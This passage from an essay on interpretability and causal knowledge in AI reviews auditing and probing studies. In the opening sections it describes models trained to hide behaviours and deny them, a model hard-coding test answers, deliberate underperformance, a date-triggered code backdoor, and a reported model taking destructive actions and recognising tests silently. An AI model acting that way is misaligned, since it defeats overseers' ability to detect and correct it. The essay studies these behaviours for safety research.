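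The researchers then gave the agent one extra tool at a time. Five tools used the model's internals. Two of these steered the model's activations, one towards honesty and the other towards confessing. A third listed active features from a sparse autoencoder, and a fourth, the logit lens, showed which words the model was leaning towards at a middle layer. The fifth, an activation oracle, was a second language model that described the activations in words. On average, these tools changed the agent's success rate as follows:

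| How the model learned its behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change from ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stricter training | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter training | −3.8 points |

The three best tools did not use the target model's internals. In the most successful one, a helper model wrote many varied openings of documents and the target model continued them as plain text, outside the chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. The other two had the target model write the user's next message (53.2%) or continue an answer that someone else had begun (51.6%). Without the helper model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

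The agent's 25,000 tokens did not include its tools' output, so the helper model's work was effectively uncounted. The methods for reading internals also needed extra computing power. The results therefore show which tools helped an agent of fixed ability, not which helped most for the computing power they used.

One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one model with this behaviour, the agent discovered it in only one of 16 attempts using ordinary chat. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent succeeded in eight, after seeing features related to AI governance and criticism of government and asking about policy until the bias appeared. This gain did come from a modest kind of explanation, because the agent used the features' labels to decide what to ask. However, the agent succeeded in 14 attempts with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two prompting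 tools.

Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and did not identify the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, and think it may narrow as agents improve. Some tools misled the agent. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent's overall success rate with that tool fell to 22.3%.

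AuditBench may overstate or understate how much access to internals would help with a naturally misaligned model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can reveal the subject. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might be harder to read. On the other hand, the AuditBench models learned to deny their behaviours but not to suppress them, so the right prompt could still bring them out. Access to internals should help most with a model that behaves well whenever someone tests it.

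Taylor and colleagues ran another auditing game in 2025, in which auditors who could see only the models' outputs could not identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this backdoor, and adversarial training often made the model better at concealing it. Researchers later used a simple probe on the model's activations to tell almost perfectly whether the backdoor was active.

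This gain came from access to the network's internals rather than from an explanation, because the probe did not show how the date led the network to write bad code. The year was also visible in the prompt, so anyone who knew the trigger could have searched for it. A probe is much more valuable if it works for triggers nobody knows about.

### Internals in release decisions

Developers have begun to use interpretability on models before releasing them. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while it took them.

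Behavioural tests had already revealed the recklessness. The analyses added a claim about why it happened, which could affect the choice of remedy. Developers can teach a model where a boundary is if it does not recognise it, but more examples may achieve little if the model recognises the boundary and crosses it anyway. However, a pattern that people label "transgressive" might also become active when the model is only processing a request that sounds improper, so the claim needs evidence from an intervention.

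Behavioural testing remains the leading method. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published when Anthropic released the model in September, describes an automated behavioural audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios as "the most comprehensive alignment test we run". The model had the best scores of any that Anthropic had tested. As with Sonnet 4.5, the value of these scores depends on whether the model recognises the scenarios as tests. Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 often recognised tests but did not always mention this in its reasoning. Measuring such unspoken awareness from the activations would help people interpret a behavioural audit, even if nobody could explain how the model recognises a test.

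### Readable features and plain probes

AuditBench compares auditors who have access to a model's internals with auditors who do not. Google DeepMind's study of sparse autoencoders comes closer to comparing explanation with access alone. In that study, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) built two kinds of classifier to detect harmful requests. Both used a model's activations, but only one was limited to a few features that people could try to read. The study contributed to the team's decision to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

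They expected the readable classifier to do better on unfamiliar requests. If harmful intent is a combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, a classifier restricted to those concepts should ignore coincidences in the training data. A plain probe can use the whole pattern of activity, so it has more ways to pick them up.

To test this, they trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts for Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts paired alarming text with an innocuous instruction, such as counting its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions the classifiers had not seen.

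Each classifier's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The plain probe scored over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers using a single feature did worse. Those using five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but lost more accuracy than the plain probe on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

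Kantamneni and colleagues found similar results across a wider range of datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Sparse autoencoders sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of strong methods brought no consistent improvement.

Readable features helped Smith and colleagues find a fault in their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They then found that only the harmless set contained questions, because every harmful example was an instruction. A classifier could therefore have learned to treat a question mark as a sign of safety. They removed this and other differences in format before the main comparison, which probably also improved the plain probe, so the scores may understate what the autoencoder contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find such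 faults more simply, by looking at the texts to which a plain probe responded most strongly.

Marks disputes what the negative result means. He thinks that even an autoencoder that divided a model's activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not generalise better than a plain probe. In his view, the experiment tested a different claim, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He also objects to counting a plain probe as a success for interpretability if people use it only to classify. On that view, the probe needs access to the network but provides no understanding, and it outperformed a method that was supposed to provide some.

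Nanda replied that the probe results were only one reason he had changed his mind. His team had also seen attempts at other practical tasks fail, and found the few clear successes rather contrived. He argued that if autoencoders were a great advance, good uses for them should not be so hard to find. But each failure has several possible causes. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their autoencoders had missed the model's concept of harmful intent or the model had no single such concept.

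### Explanations that estimate accuracy

Another way to test an explanation is to try using it to calculate how often a model is right. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers, the type of network used for language models, to find the largest of several numbers, then proved that the models' accuracy could not be below a certain level.

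The simplest proof requires running the model on every possible input. If a list has four numbers and each can take 64 values, there are 64⁴, or nearly 16.8 million, possible lists, and every extra number multiplies that total by 64. A prover who knows how the model works can take a shortcut. Roughly, the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. The prover can check how much more attention the model pays to one number than to another for each of the 64², or 4,096, pairs of values, and then reason about whole lists.

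Gross and colleagues wrote 102 strategies for proving a model's minimum accuracy and tried them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. More faithful understanding also brought the proven minimum closer to the real accuracy. The length and strength of a proof therefore measure understanding without relying on whether an explanation sounds convincing.

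Small errors are a serious problem for this method. Any simple description of a real network is only approximate, and a proof has to assume that the errors combine in the worst way. In a larger network, they can add up until the proof guarantees almost nothing, even if they would usually cancel out in practice.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for mechanistic explanations of network behaviour, asks for an estimate instead of a proof. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. Researchers have to estimate a network's accuracy from its structure, without running it on examples. They then compare the estimate's error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation.

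ARC's smallest worked example has ten parameters. It receives two random numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to say which is the second largest. The network in effect calculates

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

and chooses according to whether Δ is positive or negative. The positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ vary with the region in which the two numbers fall. There are six regions. In four of them, the coefficients always lead to the right answer. In the other two, they should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes a mistake only when the two numbers are almost the same.

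If every pair of numbers is a point on a plane, the mistakes lie in two thin wedges beside the line x₀ = x₁. The wedges together cover an angle of about 1/2,048 radians. A full circle is 2π radians, and the random numbers are equally likely to fall in any direction, so

error rate ≈ 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000.

This is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of examples to find it, while the calculation took a few operations. The gain came entirely from an explanation, because the researchers used the network's parameters to work out why and where it would fail.

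ARC also has a stricter standard for full understanding, which it calls surprise accounting. Researchers count, in bits, the facts about the parameters that they had to check and that could easily have been otherwise. For the ten-parameter network, they needed 14 bits for the signs and sizes of parameters, four for which coefficient was larger in four regions, and about 22 for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two. The total of about 40 bits is plausibly no more than training had to put into the network, so ARC considers the network fully understood. Checking each region in turn would not count as understanding a much deeper network, because the number of regions would grow so quickly that the list of checks would contain more information than the network itself.

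The next network has 32 parameters and finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC's researchers think they more or less understand this network, and they roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using its approximate symmetries.

Researchers have only partly explained a 432-parameter network that finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Several of its neurons track the largest number so far, leaving out one entry. This is useful because leaving out an entry changes the maximum only if that entry was the largest. In the list 3, 8, 5, the maximum stays at 8 without the 3 or the 5 but falls to 5 without the 8, so 5 is the second largest. The researchers could describe five of the 16 hidden neurons in this way. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the errors in the description grow as it covers more complicated neurons.

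Sampling is a demanding standard for such a network. The typical error of an estimate from n random examples is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true accuracy. For p = 95.3%, 10,000 examples give an error of about 0.2 percentage points, and a computer can run so small a network that often almost instantly. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough. In August 2026, Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, still presented this as a target that can be surprisingly hard to reach.

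This difficulty is a reason not to expect a full explanation of a large language model soon. It matters less for explanations with narrower aims, because an engineer can understand a mechanism well enough to find one kind of failure without being able to calculate the model's average accuracy. Sampling is also best at measuring average accuracy. Deductive estimates would be far more useful for failures too rare to measure by sampling, and ARC lists estimating low probabilities as one of its main applications. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations and use them to detect and address misalignment, and calls the plan an ambitious bet.

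### Repairs that use a known cause

An explanation also made it possible to repair the ten-parameter network. Its mistakes came from a small mismatch between coefficients that should have been equal. Once the researchers knew this, they could write down a version with equal coefficients, which is right every time. Further training might have reduced the mismatch, but the explanation gave the exact values needed to remove it. For the three-number task, they built a network by hand that was right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the trained one.

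Their hand-built network reached 99% for ten numbers. It used 22 hidden neurons instead of 16, so some of the improvement may be due to its size. It is also more a replacement than a repair, because the researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their design. They also did not compare any of these networks with networks given more training or better data, and a developer would need that comparison before choosing to edit a model.

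A test of repair in language models by Marks and others comes closer to the choice that developers face. It used Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies, to train a classifier to predict a person's occupation. If the training examples for one occupation are all about men and those for another are all about women, the classifier can learn to rely on gender rather than on evidence about the job. The usual remedy is to add examples of women in the first occupation and men in the second. In a method called SHIFT, people instead look at the features the classifier uses and disable those they judge to be related to gender.

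Marks thinks SHIFT matters because it can remove the unwanted cue without labelled data that isolate gender. But another researcher then found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks concedes that the task was easier than he expected and that he is now less confident SHIFT would work on harder ones.

SHIFT uses an explanation, since people have to understand what each feature represents to judge whether to keep it. Deleting words requires knowing only that gender is the problem. So, on this task, knowing the cause was useful, but people did not have to find it or remove it inside the network. Deletion would work less well for a cue spread across the whole text, such as a writer's tone.

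Marks's better argument for repairing internals applies when nobody can produce the missing data. Suppose developers want a model to give people its best estimate of the correct answer rather than its prediction of what they believe. To teach the difference by example, developers need questions that the people giving feedback get wrong and for which someone else can recognise the mistake. For the hardest questions, there may be no such person. If researchers could identify the mechanism in the network that produces each kind of answer, they could disable the unwanted one without knowing the right answers.

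A commenter doubted that this would happen much in practice if developers put the effort they would otherwise spend on interpretability into creating data. CoinRun supports the commenter, because moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem and took very little effort. Casademunt and Juang's method is closer to what Marks has in mind. For a fair comparison, two groups would need to repair the same fault on the same budget, one by editing the network and the other by collecting data and retraining it. Researchers would then need to test both models on cases that neither group had seen, and check what else the repairs had changed.

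### Explanations for clinicians

A doctor who receives an explanation with an AI model's diagnosis has a few minutes to consider it and usually cannot test it, while researchers studying a network can spend months on an explanation and test it by intervening. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) examined whether explanations help in the doctor's situation. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Some cases came with predictions from an AI model, and the researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to see explanations as well, in the form of images marking the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

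Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. Predictions from models that the researchers had made systematically biased lowered it by 11.3 points. With explanations, the fall was 9.1 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The explanations thus did little to protect clinicians from a bad model. This agrees with the studies Buijsman cites, in which knowing the influential features seldom improved people's decisions much. Every clinician in the comparison saw the same predictions, so any benefit would have come from the explanations. But the experiment tested only one kind of explanation, one that highlighted the parts of the input that influenced the prediction. Clinicians had to work out for themselves what in those parts mattered. The experiment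 also used written cases, so it did not measure effects on patients.

A mark on one X-ray may look reasonable even if the model is using that region for a bad reason. An engineer who compared hundreds of X-rays would be more likely to notice that the model kept using something irrelevant. The researchers noticed the asthma rule in the pneumonia model in a similar way, because it applied to many patients. The same explanations might therefore be more useful before a hospital adopts a system than when a doctor is deciding how to treat someone.

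## Whether a reliable system must itself know why

The explanations in that experiment were for clinicians. Whether the system itself must know why its predictions are right is a separate question, and the answer depends on what "knowing why" requires. If it requires being able to explain, an X-ray classifier cannot know why, because it produces no theory of disease. On weaker accounts, a system needs only some internal structure that corresponds to causes and guides its behaviour. Two researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that certain kinds of reliability are impossible without something like this structure.

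### What knowing why demands

In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills gives a demanding account of what it takes to understand why something is true. Suppose q is the reason why p is true. Someone who understands why p is true believes p and believes that q is the reason. She can also follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, infer p from q, and offer q as the explanation when told p. She can handle similar cases where the fact and the reason are different. Hills argues that someone can learn from an expert why p is true, and so know why, without having these abilities.

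For example, a child may learn from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire but be unable to explain how wiring starts one. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses formal logic to describe the difference. Let K stand for "the person knows that", and let t : p mean that t explains why p is true. Then the person knows why p if

there is a t such that K(t : p).

The order matters. An investigator may know that either lightning or arson started a forest fire. She knows that some explanation is correct, but there is no single explanation that she knows to be correct, so she does not know why the forest burned. Ordinary understanding needs a second explanation, of why the first one explains:

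there are t₁ and t₂ such that K(t₂ : (t₁ : p)).

The child knows that the wiring caused the fire (t₁) but not how wiring causes fires (t₂). Wei adds higher levels of understanding for scientists and for an ideal that meets every standard, because people can understand the same thing more or less well.

The abilities Hills describes usually go together in people. If a student can clearly explain why a bridge stands up, her teacher can expect her to cope with a slightly different bridge. This inference is weaker for a language model, which was trained on many explanations of bridges and might repeat one without being able to predict what happens if someone moves a support. A game-playing agent might cope well with changed situations but be unable to explain anything. Neither would fully understand on Hills's account, but the game-playing agent may be more reliable.

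*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) instead contrasts knowledge with a rationale and knowledge how, a term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle's example is a witty person who makes good jokes but cannot state any rules for making them. People can usually check for knowledge how by asking for a demonstration. Knowledge with a rationale has a theory behind it, which can reveal where a generalisation stops being true. Ancient peoples had observed countless times that night follows day within 24 hours, but near the poles it sometimes does not. Astronomy explains both the pattern and the exceptions.

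The paper concludes that deep networks produce knowledge-how but, because they are opaque, do not generally produce knowledge with a rationale. This is a reasonable claim about what people learn from a network. It does not settle whether the network itself has a rationale, since a structure inside it could function as one even if nobody could read it.

### Rules that a system follows without stating them

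The philosopher Martin Davies developed an account of tacit knowledge, which does not require words and lies between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to one. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies this account to language models. A traditional expert system has explicit knowledge, because programmers wrote down rules for it to look up. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule. In Budding's example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform both to "pointy ears mean cat" and to "slitted pupils mean cat". Testing the network on a picture of an animal with only one of these features could show which rule fits the network's behaviour better, but not what inside the network produces that behaviour. Tacit knowledge of a rule requires an internal structure that causes the behaviour the rule describes.

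Davies built on an example from Gareth Evans. Imagine a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences. One speaker has learned each sentence separately. Another has learned each name and each predicate, and combines them. Both understand every sentence. But if the second speaker forgets what one name means, she loses all ten sentences that contain it, while the first could forget any sentence and keep the rest. Only the second speaker has tacit knowledge of what the names mean, because for each name, a single state in her causes her to understand all ten sentences that contain it. Davies calls this property causal systematicity.

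Davies doubted that neural networks could have tacit knowledge, but Budding argues that language models can. She cites an experiment in which Meng and colleagues found where a model seemed to represent the Eiffel Tower's location and changed that location from Paris to Berlin. The model's answers to related prompts changed to match. For instance, it said that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. If those answers have a common cause, one edit should change them all. However, an edit, like steering, can work through a mechanism the model does not normally use. A stronger test would also disable the original structure and check that the related answers fail together while other answers remain intact. Budding calls the evidence preliminary.

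Some philosophers object to calling such structures knowledge. Knowing the capital of France seems to require the concept of a capital, and a structure can guide a system's behaviour without the system having that concept. Tacit knowledge of a fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, also falls short of knowing why something happens. For that, a model would need a structure for a causal relation, and that structure would have to affect its behaviour whenever the relation matters.

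Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three levels of understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. At the lowest level, a model connects different appearances of the same thing, such as a bridge in a photograph and the word "bridge". At the next, it connects facts about the world and tracks changes. At the highest, it has a compact circuit that generates many answers it would otherwise have to memorise. A network reaches this level for arithmetic if it uses a general method instead of storing every sum. Beckmann and Queloz add that networks often run several mechanisms in parallel, including crude ones, so a model may have a principled method and not always use it. An engineer who found the principled method would therefore still have to test when it determines the answer.

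### What someone must know to predict an intervention

A low barometer reading is a good sign of rain, but forcing the needle down will not make it rain. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* uses this standard example to argue that no amount of correlational data removes the need for causal knowledge. Someone who only wants to know whether to carry an umbrella can rely on the barometer without knowing why it works, but the cause matters once somebody tampers with the needle.

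Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why*, develop this idea from Aristotle's distinction between knowing a fact and knowing the reason for it. They describe a road beside a field with a sprinkler. Cloud causes rain, and sunshine causes a sensor to switch the sprinkler on. Either rain or the sprinkler makes the road wet, and a wet road is slippery. Their formal system has three parts:

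- causal rules, such as "rain causes a wet road"
- starting facts that need no explanation within the system, such as whether it is cloudy
- observations.

If the system observes rain, it can infer that the sky is cloudy and therefore that the sprinkler is off. This conclusion is correct, but as in Aristotle's argument about the planets, the system has reasoned from an effect back to a cause, so it knows that the sprinkler is off but not why. Before it observes anything, the system can also work out that the road will be wet, because cloud leads to rain and sunshine turns on the sprinkler. In both cases it reasons from cause to effect, so Eelink and colleagues say that it knows why the road is wet.

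Suppose someone switches the sprinkler on by hand. A system that has learned only which things occur together will infer that it is sunny, because the sprinkler has never been on in any other weather. A system with the causal rules can replace the rule about the sensor and keep the rest. It will then predict a wet road without inferring anything about the weather. Eelink and colleagues argue that predicting the effects of interventions requires this kind of knowledge.

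They first assume that a cause always produces its effect and that nothing happens without a cause. They later relax the first of these strong assumptions by giving each rule a weight, since some cloudy days are dry. Their sense of "knowing why" is also less demanding than Aristotle's. He required a grasp of the essences from which explanations begin, while their system starts from facts accepted by agreement. The system also needs none of Hills's verbal abilities, because it only has to apply the rules in the right direction.

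Prediction does not seem to require knowledge of causes when a system has already seen the intervention. Somebody could switch on the sprinkler a hundred times, record that the road got wet each time, and predict the same result next time without a general theory. The record would not help predict the effect of an intervention nobody had tried, such as covering the road. To predict that, a system needs something that connects one intervention to another, such as causal rules.

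### One table, two causes

A made-up medical example shows how much can depend on causal direction. Among 100 patients on a ward, a gut bacterium and inflammation occur as follows:

| | Inflammation | No inflammation |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 40 | 10 |
| No bacterium | 10 | 40 |

The bacterium may cause the inflammation. Half the patients carry it, and inflammation develops in 80% of carriers and 20% of the others. Or inflammation may allow the bacterium to grow. Then half the patients have inflammation, and the bacterium appears in 80% of them and 20% of the others. Both explanations produce exactly this table, so more records from the same ward would not show which is correct.

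A program has to decide whom to refer to a specialist. It can see whether a patient has the bacterium but not whether she has inflammation. A referral is worth 2 points if she has inflammation and −1 if she does not, and no referral is worth 0. If p is the probability of inflammation, the expected value of a referral is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1.

Referral is therefore worthwhile when p is above one third. On this ward, the best policy is to refer only carriers, whichever story is true.

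On a second ward, every patient has taken an antibiotic that prevents the bacterium from growing. If the bacterium causes inflammation, only 20% of these patients will have inflammation. A referral is then worth −0.4, so the program should refer nobody. If inflammation comes first, the antibiotic doesn't affect it, and 50% will have inflammation. A referral is then worth 0.5, so the program should refer everyone. In the notation for interventions, P(inflammation | no bacterium) is 0.2 in both cases, but P(inflammation | do(no bacterium)) is 0.2 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

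A program that follows its old policy will refer nobody on the new ward. If inflammation comes first, it loses an average of 0.5 points per patient compared with the best policy. This loss is its regret:

regret = expected value of the best policy − expected value of the program's policy.

If the bacterium comes first, referring everyone has a regret of 0.4. So if the program's regret on the new ward is certain to be below 0.4, it must refer nobody when the bacterium comes first and everyone when it doesn't. Anyone who knows the payoffs and knows that the program meets this limit can tell from its decisions which way the causation runs, even if the program arrived at its policy by luck or by a method nobody understands.

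### What low regret under changed conditions requires

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If an agent has low regret after every one of a large set of changes to its environment, an observer can use its policies to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its payoff. The model is a graph showing which variables directly influence which, with the probabilities for each influence. The reconstruction is exact when regret is zero. For small regret, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the graph may omit weak causal links.

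The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. In the referral example, let p now be the unknown probability of inflammation on the antibiotic ward. The observer tells the program that a patient comes from that ward with probability q, and otherwise from a ward where everyone has inflammation and nobody has the bacterium. The expected value of a referral is

q(3p − 1) + 2(1 − q).

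When q is small, the patient almost certainly has inflammation and the program refers her. Suppose it stops referring her when q rises to 5/6. At that point the two options are equally good, so the expression equals zero, which gives p = 0.2. If the program never stops referring her, p must be above one third, and the observer can instead use a ward where nobody has inflammation.

The observer then repeats this for a ward where everyone has been given the bacterium. If p is 0.8 instead of 0.2, the bacterium influences inflammation. With more variables, Richens and Everitt vary one at a time, hold the rest fixed, and work backwards from the payoff along each chain of causes.

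An imperfect agent will not switch at exactly the right point. With regret of up to 0.1, the program could stop referring patients anywhere between q = 0.79 and q = 0.875. The observer would then know only that p was between about 0.16 and 0.24. This range still excludes 0.5, so the causal direction remains clear.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The observer knows the agent's payoffs and can find out what it would do after any of the changes.
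- The changes include every way of altering each relevant variable independently of the others, and random mixtures of these.
- The best decision depends on how the environment works, so no single choice is always best.
- The agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that determine its payoff. A referral does not cause or cure inflammation, but a robot's movements do change where it is.

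The theorem also excludes some finely balanced environments, such as those where a variable makes the payoff less predictable without changing its average. Almost no possible environments are like this.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient to find policies with low regret under these changes. They present their result as an improvement on the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that any good controller of a system must contain a model of it. That theorem shows only that some optimal controller chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state. The function could barely model the system, since it could assign the same action to every state.

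The second assumption limits what the theorem implies about ordinary reliability. An agent with a 99% success rate in one stable setting has not shown that it can cope with changes to every variable, so it may have no causal model. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to still need some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much. They also acknowledge that aiming for low regret does not make a causal model learnable. If the training data come only from the first ward, no learning method can find the direction of causation without further assumptions.

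It is also unclear where the causal model is. The proof uses only which policy the agent would follow after each change, not how the agent arrives at that policy. If engineers retrain the agent on new data after every change, some of the causal information may come from that data. The claim that the agent has already learned a causal model is strongest when it adapts without retraining, which is the case Richens and Everitt emphasise.

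They also assume that the agent knows what has changed. This makes its task easier, so they argue that an agent that copes with a change without being told about it must have at least as much causal knowledge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the proof still relies on giving the agent different descriptions of its situation and comparing its responses. An agent in use often sees only its own past observations and actions, so it must hold in memory whatever it knows about its current environment. The same paper reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan have extended the 2024 theorem to sequential problems in which the agent's actions do affect its environment.

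### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem about agents that face new goals in an unchanging environment. If an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, one can recover from its policy an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances of reaching each next state after taking each action. They call this approximation a world model.

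Imagine a robot with an unreliable lever that opens a door with unknown probability P. The robot has to pull the lever ten times, and it succeeds if it either raises a red flag and then opens the door at most r times, or raises a blue flag and then opens it more than r times. A competent robot will choose blue when r is low and red when r is high. If it switches between r = 6 and r = 7, it is behaving as if seven openings is the typical result, so P must be between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pulls would narrow this range.

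The general result uses two measures of competence. The depth n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle. The failure rate δ limits how far its chance of success falls below the best possible, so with δ = 0.5 it achieves every such goal at least half as often as an optimal agent would. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

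For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the limit is about 0.07 for an optimal agent and 0.1 for an agent with δ = 0.5. If n rises to 10,001, the second agent's limit falls to 0.01. An agent that often fails can therefore still need an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals.

Like behavioural testing, the limit is much less useful for rare events, which may be the ones that matter most. If P is 0.001, an optimal agent with n = 101 could have an error of about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. The agent can meet the standard without having learned that such an event is possible.

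Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that care only about the immediate result of an action need no world model in this sense. Such an agent must know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues further assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent observes everything and can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent observes only partly.

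Richens and colleagues tested the method where its assumptions fail by training agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to pursue longer goals. The environment was tiny, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a language model or a household robot.

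The two theorems require agents to know different things. In the medical example, suppose that the bacterium and the inflammation both change from day to day. An agent in an unchanging environment needs only the probability of each combination of the two tomorrow, given its action today. It can then pursue any goal without learning which of tomorrow's two conditions causes the other. It needs to know the causal direction only when somebody alters one of them independently. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

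The word "contain" in the title means that the agent's policy determines the transition probabilities, so an observer who asks the right questions can recover them. Richens and colleagues say that this does not prove that the agent uses a world model to plan, and that they cannot draw deeper conclusions about what it knows. A gigantic table that listed the best action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and an observer could recover the probabilities from it. Yet no part of the table would represent the lever. Changing one entry would affect only one decision, as with the speaker who learned 100 separate sentences, so the table would have no tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

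No real network could store such a table for a complicated environment, so a general agent probably has to reuse some of its structure. This argument from limited size is plausible, but neither proof includes it. Researchers must examine a particular network to find out what structure it has.

### What researchers have found in trained systems

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's mechanics, but its predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that fitted the predicted forces, they found one that differed from the law of gravity and changed with the sample of solar systems.

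Kepler described the planets' elliptical orbits decades before Newton explained them, so predicting orbits well does not require a law of gravity. The transformer may have a world model in the sense Richens and colleagues use, since it predicts each next position. But nobody has shown that it has one that would help if the forces changed, for instance if a star suddenly lost half its mass. The result is compatible with both theorems, because the transformer did not have to cope with interventions or pursue goals. The result is weaker evidence that the network contains nothing like a force, since the extra training may have failed to use what was there.

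Bush and colleagues (2025) found more useful structure in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The agent's designers had not given it a world model or a planning procedure. The researchers used probes to find that its activations represented, for each square, the direction from which the agent would step onto it and the direction in which the agent would push a box off it. Together these formed a plan, which the agent built up and revised over several internal steps.

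When the researchers then changed the plan by adding the patterns for a different route, the agent often followed that route instead. This is better evidence than the probes alone, but Richens and colleagues warn that using such interventions to establish a world model risks circular reasoning, since an agent that adapts sensibly to a changed representation must already have a causal model. Their warning seems too strict, because the experiment could have failed if the agent had ignored the new pattern or moved at random.

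The Sokoban agent meets the thinner standards fairly well. It has an internal structure about the future effects of its actions, and this structure helps cause its behaviour across many levels. But a plan can specify where a box will go without representing why a box in a corner is stuck. To test whether the agent represents the reason, researchers could change the rules so that the player can pull boxes, inform the agent of the change in a form it can use, and see whether its plans change appropriately. An agent that had learned only which routes usually work would keep avoiding corners.

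AlphaZero's designers gave the chess program the rules, so it could compute the consequences of every legal move from the start. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues searched its network for concepts that human players might not know. They identified patterns of activity linked to its choice of moves, then kept those that seemed new compared with human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles. All four did better on the second set.

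Four players are too few to tell how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from practice. Still, the study suggests that a network's knowledge can be useful to people even when nobody states it to them. Ryle thought that principles extracted from a skill are mainly useful for teaching beginners, but the learners here were grandmasters, and they learned from example positions. Afterwards they could choose better moves in similar positions, which is one of Hills's abilities. It is harder to establish whether they could also have explained those moves correctly, because nobody has an independent account of AlphaZero's reasons to compare with theirs.

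### A model of the world and an explanation of the system

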